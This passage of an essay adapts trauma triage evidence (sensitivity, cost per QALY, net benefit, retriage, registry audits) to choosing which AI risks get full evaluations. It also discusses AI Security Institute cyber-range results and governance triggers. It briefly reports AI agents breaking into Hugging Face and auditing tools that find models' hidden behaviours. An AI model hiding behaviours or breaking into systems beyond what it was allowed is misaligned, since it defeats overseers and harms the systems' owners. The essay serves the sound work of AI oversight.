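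Even so, the sensitivity target has proved very hard to reach. *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines* covered 53,487 injured people in the United States and found a sensitivity of 66.2% and a specificity of 87.8%. Among older adults, sensitivity was 51.8%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* notes that Dutch authorities allow up to 10% undertriage, and that no trauma system where smaller hospitals also treat serious injuries meets either limit with acceptable overtriage.

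Raising sensitivity further might not be worth the money. *Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults* compared current practice, which had a sensitivity of 87.2%, with two alternatives, using data on 79,937 American patients. In a trauma system, a strategy with a sensitivity of 71.2% would lead to 5.2 more deaths a year and save about $780,000. One with a sensitivity of 98.6% would save 3.7 more lives a year but cost an extra $8.78 million. Current practice therefore costs about $150,000 for each life it saves over the less sensitive strategy, and the more sensitive strategy would cost about $2.4 million for each further life.

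Newgard, Fischer and colleagues also say that their guideline is not meant for mass-casualty events. Its targets would suit AI evaluators only when they have spare capacity for the false alarms.

### How much sensitivity is worth in England

Health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. The body that advises England's health service on value for money usually accepts treatments that cost up to £20,000 per QALY, and sometimes up to £30,000. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) used these limits to compare nine triage rules.

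The model simulated 25,000 patients injured where crews would have to drive past a local hospital to reach a major trauma centre. Severely injured patients treated only at a local hospital were 25% more likely to die within 30 days in the model. The nine rules came from a single American dataset, so the differences between them represent a realistic trade-off. The table leaves out three rules that were poorer value than a combination of the others. Each cost per QALY is for moving to that rule from the one above it.

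| Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients treated at a major centre, per 100,000 | Cost per extra QALY |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 28.4% | 88.6% | 18,448 | |
| 57.0% | 80.0% | 27,670 | £25,039 |
| 64.2% | 76.1% | 31,505 | £27,311 |
| 87.5% | 62.8% | 44,499 | £27,624 |
| 90.4% | 58.4% | 48,516 | £35,791 |
| 99.8% | 2.5% | 97,810 | £77,477 |

The best rule at a limit of £20,000 has a sensitivity of 28.4%, while the best rule at £30,000 has a sensitivity of 87.5%. Acceptable undertriage is therefore 72% or 12.5%, depending on which end of the usual range the government chooses.

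The answer changes so much because the average patient gains so little. Going from the first rule to the fourth costs £339 per patient and adds 0.013 QALYs, or about five days of full health. Most patients have minor injuries and gain nothing. Local hospitals also later transfer about a third of the severely injured patients whom the first sort missed.

Small changes to the assumptions also alter the result. Pollard and colleagues assumed that only severely injured patients benefit from a major centre. When they assumed that moderately injured patients get a quarter as much benefit, the best rule at £30,000 per QALY was to send nearly everybody. Removing the extra payments that major centres receive for both severe and moderate injuries made the 87.5% rule best even at £20,000. When the researchers used a single best estimate for every input, instead of allowing for uncertainty, every step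 up in sensitivity cost more than £30,000 per QALY.

The model is therefore weak evidence for any particular cut-off, but it shows that the best cut-off can depend more on the value of an extra detection than on the accuracy of the rules.

### Net benefit and the threshold probability

A simpler method, which doesn't require a model of each patient's lifetime, starts from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of a serious condition at which a person would want to act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies would be unnecessary, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

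The same calculation works in reverse. If a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, as *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains.

The threshold makes it possible to express both kinds of error in the same unit:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × odds at the threshold

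The first part is the share of all patients whom the rule correctly flags. The second is the share of all patients whom it wrongly flags, multiplied by the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one correct detection. At a threshold of 10%, that ratio is 10 to 90, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct detection.

### Twenty-two tools compared

*Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird et al., 2026) applied this formula to adult triage tools in four English regions. A random sample of 1,733 patients contained only 54 serious cases, so the study added 874 more from the national trauma registry, for a total of 2,607 patients. It used ambulance records to work out what each of 22 tools would have decided for each patient, and checked whether the patient would have benefited from fast treatment at a major centre.

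For 18 of the tools, another tool or a mixture of two others did better. The other four were the Trauma Score, an old scoring system that found only 10% of serious cases, and three tools that the MATTS project designed to be sensitive, balanced or specific.

| MATTS tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Serious cases found, per 1,000 patients | False alarms, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
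| Sensitive | 0.72 | 0.76 | 22.3 | 232.6 |
| Balanced | 0.58 | 0.87 | 18.0 | 126.0 |
| Specific | 0.37 | 0.95 | 11.5 | 48.5 |

The last two columns use the study's prevalence of 3.1%, or 31 serious cases per 1,000 patients. At a threshold of 5%, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, so each false alarm counts as 1/19 of a detection. The balanced tool's 126 false alarms therefore offset 126/19, or 6.6, of its 18 detections, leaving a net benefit of 11.4 per 1,000 patients. This is equivalent to finding 11.4 serious cases with no false alarms. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

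| Strategy | Net benefit at 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag everyone | 11.2 | −20.0 | −76.7 |
| Sensitive tool | **17.6** | 10.1 | −3.5 |
| Balanced tool | 15.4 | **11.4** | 4.0 |
| Specific tool | 10.5 | 8.9 | **6.1** |

Each tool is best at one of the three thresholds. Which tool is best changes at thresholds of about 4% and 8%, and below about 1.2% flagging everyone is better than using any of them. A negative figure means that flagging nobody would be better than using the tool, as with the sensitive tool at a threshold of 10%.

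Fuller and colleagues report that the specific tool is best for people who would accept between 6 and 16 false alarms per serious case. The rounded figures above give a range of about 5 to 12. The ranges probably differ because the researchers' curve used a lower prevalence; 2.4% would give almost exactly their range.

Prevalence can matter even more. If a quarter of the patients had serious injuries and the tools were just as accurate, flagging everyone would be the best strategy at a threshold of 10%. AI evaluators can't copy a cut-off from ambulance services, because serious cases may be much more common among the AI risks on their list.

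The comparison may also slightly favour the MATTS tools. *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* (Fuller, Howes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts who designed the specific tool adjusted it after seeing early results from the validation study. The study also assumed that crews would follow each tool exactly, without using their own judgement, which is rare in practice.

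### A threshold for AI risks

The same reasoning can apply to AI evaluation, although this is an inference from medicine. The threshold is the lowest chance of a serious risk at which a full evaluation is worth the evaluators' time. Suppose a full evaluation takes 15 evaluator-days, and a team is willing to spend 150 evaluator-days to find one serious risk. Its threshold is 15/150, or 10%.

Catastrophic harm lowers the threshold because finding the risk is worth more. If the team would spend 1,500 evaluator-days to find a risk that could kill thousands of people, its threshold for that risk is 1%. Irreversible harm also lowers the threshold. If a lab can withdraw a model after the first few incidents, finding the risk before release prevents only those incidents. But if the first incident can't be undone, or the lab has published the model's weights, finding the risk after release helps much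 less, so finding it before release is worth more.

The threshold also depends on how much of the harm the lab could prevent. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth taking when a patient's risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. Likewise, a lab with an effective safeguard should run a full evaluation at a lower chance of danger than a lab with a poor one.

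A screen is useful only if its result can move a risk from one side of the threshold to the other. In the earlier example with 12 risks, a flagged risk had a 50% chance of being serious and an unflagged one had a 10% chance. With a threshold of 20%, only the flagged risks would get a full evaluation. With a threshold of 1%, all 12 would, because even an unflagged risk is ten times as likely to be serious as the threshold requires. To bring unflagged risks down to 1% with the same rate of false alarms, the screen would need to catch about 98% of serious risks. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' test of automated auditing found 58% of hidden behaviours.

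Evaluators should therefore use different cut-offs for different risks. The English data support this even when the harm is the same. A positive result from the specific tool meant a 13% chance of serious injury among older patients, but only 9% among people with stab or gunshot wounds. At a threshold of 10%, older patients with a positive result would go to a major centre, but people with stab or gunshot wounds would not.

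No one can estimate the harm from an AI catastrophe precisely, so a team may be able to say only that its threshold is between 0.5% and 5%. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing the options across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. A team whose members disagree about the harm may still find that one screen is best at every threshold in that range.

### When capacity sets the cut-off

At a threshold of 1%, the team with 12 risks should fully evaluate all of them. That would take 180 evaluator-days, but the team has only 75. The formula doesn't account for this shortage because it assumes that the team can run every full evaluation it considers worthwhile.

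By running a full evaluation, the team therefore gives up the chance to find a serious risk elsewhere in those 15 days. If the team evaluates risks in order of expected benefit per evaluator-day, the cut-off is the point at which it runs out of days. Some trauma systems similarly set a higher bar for sending patients to major centres, and Fuller, Howes and colleagues list limited room at those centres among the reasons.

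The threshold is still worth calculating, because the gap between it and the cut-off the team has to use shows how much testing the team is leaving undone. If a full evaluation is worthwhile at a 1% chance of danger but the team has to stop at 50%, about seven risks that deserve a full evaluation won't get one. That is a reason to hire more evaluators, postpone the release or restrict who can use the model.

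A lab should also say whether its cut-off excluded a risk because the risk was too unlikely or because the lab ran out of time to test it. These reasons call for different responses from a regulator, but a report could describe the risk in either case as falling below the threshold for testing.

### A better screen or a looser cut-off

A team that is missing too many serious risks can lower its cut-off or improve its screen. *Optimal Approach to Improving Trauma Triage Decisions* (2012) compared the equivalent choices for American doctors at hospitals without trauma centres, who were transferring only 30% of patients with moderate to severe injuries. One hypothetical programme would make doctors more willing to transfer patients, for example by paying hospitals for transfers, and the other would train doctors to recognise which patients needed to be transferred.

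The researchers assumed that the looser cut-off would increase transfers of seriously injured patients by 40% and of patients with minor injuries by 20%. They assumed that training would be half as effective for the seriously injured but would cause no extra false alarms. Training cost $62,799 per QALY gained compared with current practice. Moving from training to the looser cut-off cost $104,975 for each additional QALY, slightly above the usual American limit of $100,000.

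Training was therefore the better choice even though it helped fewer patients. It was still better if it was 40% as effective as the looser cut-off and cost three times as much. However, it was the most cost-effective option in only 62% of simulations, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that training adds no false alarms. The looser cut-off was also reasonable value compared with doing nothing, at about $83,000 per QALY. The model left out the effect of sending more patients to busy trauma centres, and including it would probably have strengthened the case for training.

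The MATTS data show that switching tools can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, which changing a tool's cut-off cannot do. A tool from the Australian state of Victoria had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.75. Per 1,000 patients, the sensitive MATTS tool would find about four more serious cases and cause about ten fewer false alarms.

For AI evaluators with fixed capacity, a looser cut-off may not find more of the serious risks. The table uses the earlier example of a team with 12 risks, three of them serious, and time for five full evaluations. The improved figures are illustrative. As before, if the screen flags more than five risks, the team chooses among them at random, and if it flags fewer, the team fills the remaining places at random from the unflagged risks.

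| Screen | Serious risks flagged | Other risks flagged | Full evaluations | Serious risks tested, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 75% | 25% | 5 | 2.2 |
| Looser cut-off | 90% | 50% | 5 | 1.9 |
| Better screen | 85% | 15% | 5 | 2.6 |
| Better screen, after 15 days' work on it | 85% | 15% | 4 | 2.4 |

The looser cut-off flags more of the serious risks, but it also flags so many other risks that the team tests fewer serious ones. The better screen helps even if the team has to give up one of its five full evaluations to free resources for it. If the screen still works on the next model, the team can run all five evaluations again and test an average of 2.6 serious risks.

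This is a good reason to spend some evaluator-days on improving screens before lowering the cut-off, particularly for risks that will recur in every new model. But nobody knows whether 15 days of work would improve an AI screen this much. The trauma study also found that the looser cut-off became the better choice if care at trauma centres was cheaper. Similarly, if a full evaluation took two days instead of 15, the team could test all 12 risks in 24 days and would not need a screen.

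## Retriage: ranking again after the first decision

A team's screen will miss some serious risks at any cut-off the team has the capacity to use. Retriage gives the team a second chance to find them by ranking cases again after the first decision and moving those that need it to a higher level of attention. Emergency services do this at the scene, at the hospital door, and when they transfer patients between hospitals. The evidence is best for transfers, and it suggests that moving badly injured patients to better-equipped hospitals saves lives, but that most patients who might benefit are never transferred.

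### At the scene and the hospital door

A casualty's rank can go out of date within minutes. Someone with internal bleeding may be talking when a police officer arrives and unconscious a quarter of an hour later. Responders using Ten Second Triage should therefore sort everyone again about every 15 minutes. Hospital staff sort patients again when they arrive, usually with better equipment and a more senior doctor.

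Repeated sorting can catch patients who have got worse and patients the first responder misjudged. The 2026 field test of Ten Second Triage gives a rough idea of how well a second pass corrects misjudgements, because the actors' injuries presumably stayed the same between passes. The second pass raised the share of casualties in the right category from 76% to 84% in one run, but lowered it from 89% to 81% in the other. Two runs prove little, but they show that a second pass can make sorting less accurate.

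### Dutch patients who moved and patients who stayed

*The influence of inter-hospital transfers on mortality in severely injured patients* covers 3,932 severely injured people in eight Dutch ambulance regions from 2015 to 2017. Crews took 1,065 of them (27%) to hospitals below the top level of trauma care. Those hospitals later transferred 322 of these patients (30%) to a top-level centre.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, transferred patients were 0.26 times as likely to die within 24 hours as patients who stayed (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.68), and 0.65 times as likely to die within 30 days (0.46 to 0.92). The differences were much less striking before adjustment.

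| | Transferred (322) | Stayed (743) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median age | 58 | 70 |
| Critically injured | 44% | 22% |
| Serious head injury | 72% | 54% |
| Died within 24 hours | 10 (3.1%) | 27 (3.6%) |
| Died within 30 days | 39 (12.1%) | 115 (15.5%) |

Nearly all of the apparent benefit at 24 hours comes from the adjustment, which gave some patients more weight than others so that the two groups matched on age, injuries, vital signs and distance from a top-level centre. Adjusting was reasonable because the transferred patients were much more badly injured, which raised their risk of death. But the researchers did not adjust for other illnesses or for patients' wishes about intensive treatment, and either could have kept a dying patient at the first hospital.

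Survivorship bias is a further problem, because patients had to live long enough to be transferred. The transferred patients took a median of just over four hours to reach the top-level centre. Someone who died after two hours, while a doctor was still arranging the ambulance, counts as a patient who stayed, which makes transfer look better than it is.

The researchers partly dealt with this by leaving out six patients who died in the emergency department. The relative risks barely changed and were now 0.30 and 0.67. But patients who died early in an operating theatre or an intensive care bed still counted against staying.

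A stricter check counts only the people alive after 24 hours, by which time most of the transfers had taken place. By day 30, 29 of the 312 transferred patients in this group (9%) had died, compared with 88 of the 716 who stayed (12%). Mortality was still lower among transferred patients, but the difference is unadjusted and small enough to be due to chance. The 24-hour result therefore probably overstates the benefit of transfer, and a reduction of up to a third over 30 days is more believable.

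A plausible mechanism is access to brain surgery, which only the top-level Dutch centres offer around the clock. Forty of the transferred patients had an operation to open the skull there, and none of the patients who stayed had one. For severe chest injuries, the researchers found no clear benefit, although the estimate was so uncertain (0.25 to 1.47 at 30 days) that a large benefit remains possible. Moving a patient presumably helps most when the second hospital can provide care the first one can't.

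### A French study that found no difference

Hamada, Delhaye and colleagues (2019), in *Direct transport vs secondary transfer to level I trauma centers*, studied 4,412 road-crash victims admitted to the Paris region's six top-level trauma centres between 2015 and 2017. Of these, 381 had gone to another hospital first. The transferred patients' adjusted odds of death within 30 days were 0.80 times those of patients who came directly (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.9).

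This is consistent with the Dutch result. The Dutch researchers compared missed patients who were transferred with those who stayed, while Hamada and colleagues compared missed patients who were transferred with patients whom crews had ranked correctly. If transfer corrects the original mistake, the two French groups should do about equally well. But the confidence interval is so wide that the transferred patients' odds of death could have been anywhere from a third of the other group's to nearly double.

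Survivorship bias is more serious here, because the comparison includes only people who reached a trauma centre alive. Of these, 9 of the 381 who were transferred died (2%), compared with 269 of the 4,031 who came directly (7%). Another 43 people died in lower-level hospitals. Adding them to the transferred group would raise its mortality to 52 out of 424, or 12%. That figure is too high, because it leaves out the seriously injured people who survived in lower-level hospitals, but the missing deaths could still reverse the comparison.

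Speed may explain why only some transfers repair the mistake. *User-Centered Design of Trauma Systems Solutions for Retriage of Patients With Injury* (Slocum, Jelke and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which patients transferred within two hours of arriving at the wrong hospital died about as often as those taken directly to the right one.

### Most missed American patients never move

The American College of Surgeons' *Half of Critically Injured Patients First Seen at Level III or Non-Trauma* (2025) describes a national study of 2019 data on 146,816 visits by severely injured adults to mid-level (Level III) trauma centres or hospitals that were not trauma centres. In 84,695 of these visits (58%), the hospital admitted the patient instead of arranging a transfer to a higher-level centre.

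Distance does not seem to have been the main obstacle. A hospital's odds of keeping a patient were more than five times as high if it was in a city, and nearly three times as high if it was a Level III centre. This is probably because staff at a hospital with some surgeons and trauma experience are more confident that they can cope, whereas staff at a small rural hospital know that they can't. The data can't confirm this, and some of the confident staff may have been right. The study counted everyone with a high injury score, whether or not a transfer would have helped.

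Being 80 or over also raised the odds of staying by 68%. In the Dutch study, 58% of the patients who stayed were 65 or over, compared with 35% of those who moved. Ambulance crews already miss older people most often, so the second decision tends to repeat the mistakes of the first. Some older patients may have stayed for good reasons, but a doctor who relies on the same reassuring signs as the paramedic is unlikely to correct the paramedic's error.

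Many hospitals also have no written rule for retriage. Slocum and colleagues report that only 22 states have guidelines, and that their clinical criteria vary widely.

### Written triggers in Los Angeles

Under Los Angeles County's *Emergency Department Interfacility Transfer Checklist for Trauma Re-Triage* (2024), for example, a patient qualifies for an emergency transfer by meeting any one of its criteria.

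| Type of sign | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Circulation | Persistent signs of poor circulation, or an immediate need for blood |
| Breathing | Needs a breathing tube |
| Consciousness | Below 9 on a 15-point coma scale, or a fall of 2 or more points under observation |
| Injury | A penetrating wound to the head, neck, chest or abdomen, or a limb that has lost its pulse or has nerve and blood-vessel damage |
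| Judgement | The emergency physician thinks the patient will very probably need treatment to save life or limb within 2 hours |

The rule about a falling coma score identifies patients who still look fairly well but are getting worse. The wound criterion covers a patient with a stab wound to the chest, whom START or SALT could rank as delayed if the vital signs were normal. But an alert 85-year-old with slow bleeding in the brain after a fall would meet only the last criterion, the doctor's judgement, which counts as much as any measurement. The checklist therefore depends mainly on that judgement for the patients whom triage most often misses.

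Under the checklist, the emergency physician then phones a surgeon or emergency physician at the trauma centre. A named doctor must accept the patient, and the centre must have room. Staff copy the records, test results and scans, and call an ambulance through the emergency number once the patient and the paperwork are ready.

Staff can use this fast route only until the first hospital admits the patient. After that, they have to book a private ambulance. The restriction keeps emergency ambulances free of routine work, but a patient who gets worse on a ward has a slower route to another hospital than one who gets worse in the emergency department.

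### What blocks a transfer in Illinois

Between March 2022 and August 2023, Slocum and colleagues asked 49 surgeons, nurses, coordinators and other staff from 12 Illinois hospitals what went wrong with transfers. Staff at the sending hospitals struggled to decide which signs should start a transfer and to find a top-level centre with a free bed. Staff at the receiving hospitals described problems arranging transport and getting clinical data and scans from the sending hospital.

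The participants proposed 70 remedies, which the researchers condensed into ten. The ten included a checklist of standard criteria, much like the one in Los Angeles, and a single office to coordinate transfers. The participants' top choice was a shared tracker of free beds at top-level centres, which was updated hourly in the final design.

The researchers tested designs on staff rather than patients, so nobody knows yet whether the tracker would get more people moved. Still, it matters that the people who do this work put finding a bed ahead of better criteria. A more sensitive checklist won't help a doctor who has already recognised a dangerous injury and then spends an hour phoning full hospitals.

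### How quickly an AI risk's rank can expire

An AI model's rank can become outdated even faster than evaluators can build a new test. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the hardest of the institute's cyber ranges. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weak route for models to find, and the models worked without human help.

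The table combines the run counts with median times and costs from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and rated its cyberattack ability High rather than Critical. By 7 August, the company could no longer rule out Critical ability in the forthcoming GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute tested Astra from 10 to 13 November. An evaluator who had carried over the July rank would have been wrong within four months.

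The change in ability was probably less abrupt than it looks from these results, because a model either solves the range or fails. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a very large improvement, but the older model was already well above zero. A screen that records partial progress can therefore give an earlier warning than one that records only success or failure.

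The conditions also helped the models. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that, according to the institute, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

That last caveat means that even the older model's low rank was provisional. Suppose the institute gave 12 attempts to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 12 about 7% of the time. If someone later finds a better way to prompt a model, its rank may need to change even if the model is unchanged.

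The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. Evaluators who find that a risk needs another look may therefore have no suitable test for it. They need to start building the next test while the current one is still hard.

### A retriage rule for AI risks

The following rule is an inference from medicine that nobody has tested on AI. It applies to risks that evaluators ranked "test later", "watch" or "no test needed". As in Los Angeles, any one trigger is enough.

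| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability jump | The score on a related test rises by more than a margin fixed in advance |
| New tools or autonomy | The model gets internet access, more computing power per task, or permission to run for days unsupervised |
| Incident | This model or a similar one causes harm, or nearly does |
| Outside report | A researcher, user or government body sends evidence of a dangerous ability |
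| Evaluator's concern | A member of the evaluation team thinks the rank is wrong and writes down why |

After most triggers, evaluators would screen the risk again within a few days and move it to "test now" if the harm could be severe and they could not rule it out. Where they can, they should use a different screen from the first one, to avoid repeating its mistakes. After an incident involving a potentially severe risk, they should skip the screen, because actual harm is better evidence than a quick test.

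The margin for a capability jump should be large enough to exclude routine improvements. New models beat old ones on almost everything, so if any improvement set off the trigger, every release would return the whole list to the queue. An increase from 34 to 86 solved challenges should clearly count, but an increase from 34 to 37 probably shouldn't, unless the three additional challenges were of a kind no model had solved before.

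Evaluators should screen each low-ranked risk again after a set time, even if nothing has triggered a review. If a risk becomes serious at a random moment, a six-monthly check will find it three months late on average, and a monthly check two weeks late, assuming the check works. Screening seven low-ranked risks at half an evaluator-day each takes 3.5 evaluator-days, which comes to 7 a year for six-monthly checks and 42 for monthly ones. A sensible compromise would be to check potentially catastrophic risks monthly and the others less often.

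**Someone should be entitled to escalate.** In Los Angeles, one emergency physician can start a transfer on judgement alone. The testers who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt slightly off had no comparable power, and OpenAI released it. Under this rule, any evaluator could order a short investigation, perhaps two days long, without permission. A manager could overrule the evaluator but would have to record a reason. To limit false alarms, the team could cap the number of investigations each person may order in a quarter.

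The rule should name in advance a receiving team to carry out the full evaluation of each kind of risk. A biological risk needs a team with a biologist, and an outside team needs a signed agreement and access to the model. The first evaluators should pass on their prompts, tools and transcripts so that the receiving team doesn't spend its first days recreating them. Evaluation organisations could also share a list of who has free time, like the Illinois bed tracker.

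The earlier budget reserved 10 of its 100 evaluator-days, which is too few for a full evaluation of 15. Dropping the fifth planned evaluation would raise the reserve to 25, but that evaluation would have found 0.28 serious risks on average. The larger reserve is worthwhile only if the triggers pick out risks with a better than 28% chance of being serious. If the triggers are too vague to do this, the team would be worse off than with no reserve for retriage.

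This route should stay open after the first decision takes effect, unlike the emergency route in Los Angeles. Once a lab releases a model, millions of people start using it in ways evaluators did not try, so some of the best evidence arrives after the release. The lab can still restrict the model or add safeguards then, unless it has published the weights.

### When current rules call for another test

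Several parts of this rule already exist in law or company policy. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed of these. According to the European Commission, companies can rely on it to comply with their duties under the AI Act.

Under the code, companies carry out quick evaluations throughout a model's life at "trigger points", which they must describe and justify in their frameworks. They can set these points by time, computing power, stage of development, level of user access or the tools available to the model. Depending on the results, a company may have to investigate further or repeat the full risk assessment.

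A signatory must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report. The table compares these grounds with those in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI wrote partly to meet the code.

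| Part of the retriage rule | EU code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | Included | Included |
| New tools or autonomy | Includes new tools and more computing power | Covers changes in use or integration that materially increase risk |
| Incident | Serious incidents and near misses, including those with similar models | Serious incidents |
| Outside report | Includes better test methods and evidence that earlier tests were wrong | Accepts reports of possible incidents from users, regulators and the press |
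| Evaluator's concern | Encourages staff to raise concerns, but does not make a concern a trigger | Accepts reports of possible incidents from employees |
| Maximum interval | Six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Decides every six months whether to update |

The code's inclusion of near misses with similar models is especially useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies with similar agents had a reason to review their own rankings. Medicine has no good equivalent, because one patient's bleeding doesn't mean another patient is bleeding.

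The code also requires each Model Report to list conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. If one of these conditions comes true, the company must repeat the assessment. OpenAI says it documents such conditions. A risk ranked "watch" needs a similar record of the evidence that would move it to a higher rank.

The rules on timing are weaker. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The authorities could therefore learn about an incident within a week but wait months to hear whether the company had changed its view of the risk.

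The six-month limit has three exceptions. A company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it at the top of the range within a month, or if it is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed. The first exception is the most doubtful. The code applies it only if the model's abilities, tendencies and access are all unchanged, while OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities have not "materially changed". A model with the same capabilities but access to new tools could qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the code's, although OpenAI might still review it on other grounds.

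OpenAI is also less firm about quick retests, which it says it "may from time to time" run, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. This flexibility is useful to the company, but it means an outsider could not say that OpenAI had missed a retest.

Neither document gives an individual evaluator the right to reopen a ranking. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The EU code requires a company to give the people responsible for managing risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, but does not require it to reserve any of these resources for retriage. Even with excellent triggers, a company could have nobody available to respond to them if every evaluator is busy with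 the next release.

Google's checks on later versions of a model and Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are partial versions of the same rule. Like the EU code, they would have led to a new assessment of a model as new as GPT-6 Astra. They are less likely to make a lab reassess a risk it ranked low in a model that is already in use and has not obviously changed.

### How much retriage can make up for a weak screen

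A simple formula gives the share of serious risks that a team still misses after retriage:

final misses = (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − share retriaged)

The share retriaged is the share of missed serious risks that the team later moves up to a full evaluation. The table uses the sensitivity of two of the English ambulance tools, 58% for the balanced MATTS tool and 72% for the sensitive one. For the share retriaged, it uses 30% from the Dutch study, 42% from the American study, and a hypothetical 70%.

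| Share retriaged | Final misses, 58% sensitivity | Final misses, 72% sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 42% | 28% |
| 30% | 29% | 20% |
| 42% | 24% | 16% |
| 70% | 13% | 8% |

If a screen catches 58% of serious risks and the team retriages 70% of the ones it misses, 13% are still missed. With a screen that catches 72% and retriage of 42% of the misses, 16% are still missed. The weaker screen does better in this comparison as long as the team retriages more than 61% of what it misses. It also raises far fewer false alarms at the start, since the balanced tool wrongly flags little more than half as many patients as the sensitive one. Retriage would cancel some of that saving because it also produces false alarms.

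This is encouraging for AI evaluators, because the best automated auditing tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment also detected 58% of hidden behaviours. But 70% is a demanding target. It is more than double the Dutch rate, and Dutch hospitals could examine and scan the patients they were deciding about.

Repeated reviews could make up for a low catch rate. If each review caught 30% of the serious risks still missing, three reviews would reduce final misses from 42% to 14%. At one review every six months, this would take a year and a half, and users would probably have moved on to a newer model by then. The calculation also assumes that a risk missed twice is no harder to find the third time, which is unlikely if the reviewers keep using similar tests.

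Counting late retriage can make the result look better than it is. If a team eventually retriages 70% of the risks it missed, but half of those only after they have caused harm, it has retriaged 35% in time. The final miss rate before harm is then 27%, not 13%. For risks that could cause irreversible harm, only retriage before the first incident should count.

If full evaluations recognised only 80% of serious risks, as in the earlier example, the team with the weaker screen and 70% retriage would miss 30% of serious risks, and the team with the stronger screen and 42% retriage would miss 33%. Better retriage would still help, but the quality of the full evaluation would matter more than the difference between the two teams.

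The share retriaged is the hardest number to obtain. A team might find that its triggers respond to 70% of the serious risks it knows about, but its screen had already flagged many of those. If the triggers respond to only 40% of the risks the screen missed, final misses are 25%. An AI team has no equivalent of hospital records in which to find the rest of its misses, so it would have to test some low-ranked risks at random, without waiting for a trigger, to estimate the true share.

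## Auditing the low-ranked risks to measure what was missed

A team that fully evaluates only the risks it ranked high cannot know its undertriage rate. Suppose the team with 12 risks evaluates five of them and finds that two are serious. Its undertriage rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the other seven is serious, to 78% (7 out of 9), if all of them are. The team's records would be identical in both cases. Medical researchers call this problem partial verification, because only some cases get the more reliable test. Trauma researchers get around it by finding out what happened to patients whom crews ranked low. AI evaluators could get around it by fully evaluating a random sample of low-ranked risks.

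### How trauma researchers find missed patients

The Trauma Audit and Research Network, England's trauma registry, collects records from every hospital that receives trauma patients. If an ambulance crew underestimates a head injury and takes the patient to a small local hospital, the hospital still reports the injury and the treatment. The registry's coders then grade how severe the injury was.

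For the MATTS project, Fuller and colleagues linked these records to ambulance records using the number on each ambulance report form. Where the number was missing or wrong, research paramedics looked for a match by age, time, place and ambulance call sign, and a second researcher checked the match. The people who extracted the ambulance data did not know which patients were seriously injured, so the outcome could not influence how they read an ambiguous note.

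The researchers also needed an agreed reference standard, and they used a published consensus definition that covers urgent treatments, single injuries that need a specialist, combinations of injuries, and whether the patient could benefit from specialist care. The choice of standard greatly affects the measured rate of undertriage. In their study of crews' actual decisions, Fuller and colleagues found a rate of 53% by this definition, but only 20% among patients who needed urgent treatment.

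The random sample in MATTS contained 54 serious cases, so an estimate that a triage tool catches 58% of serious cases would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. MATTS cut the margin to about 3 points by using a case-cohort design, which adds every other known serious case from the same population.

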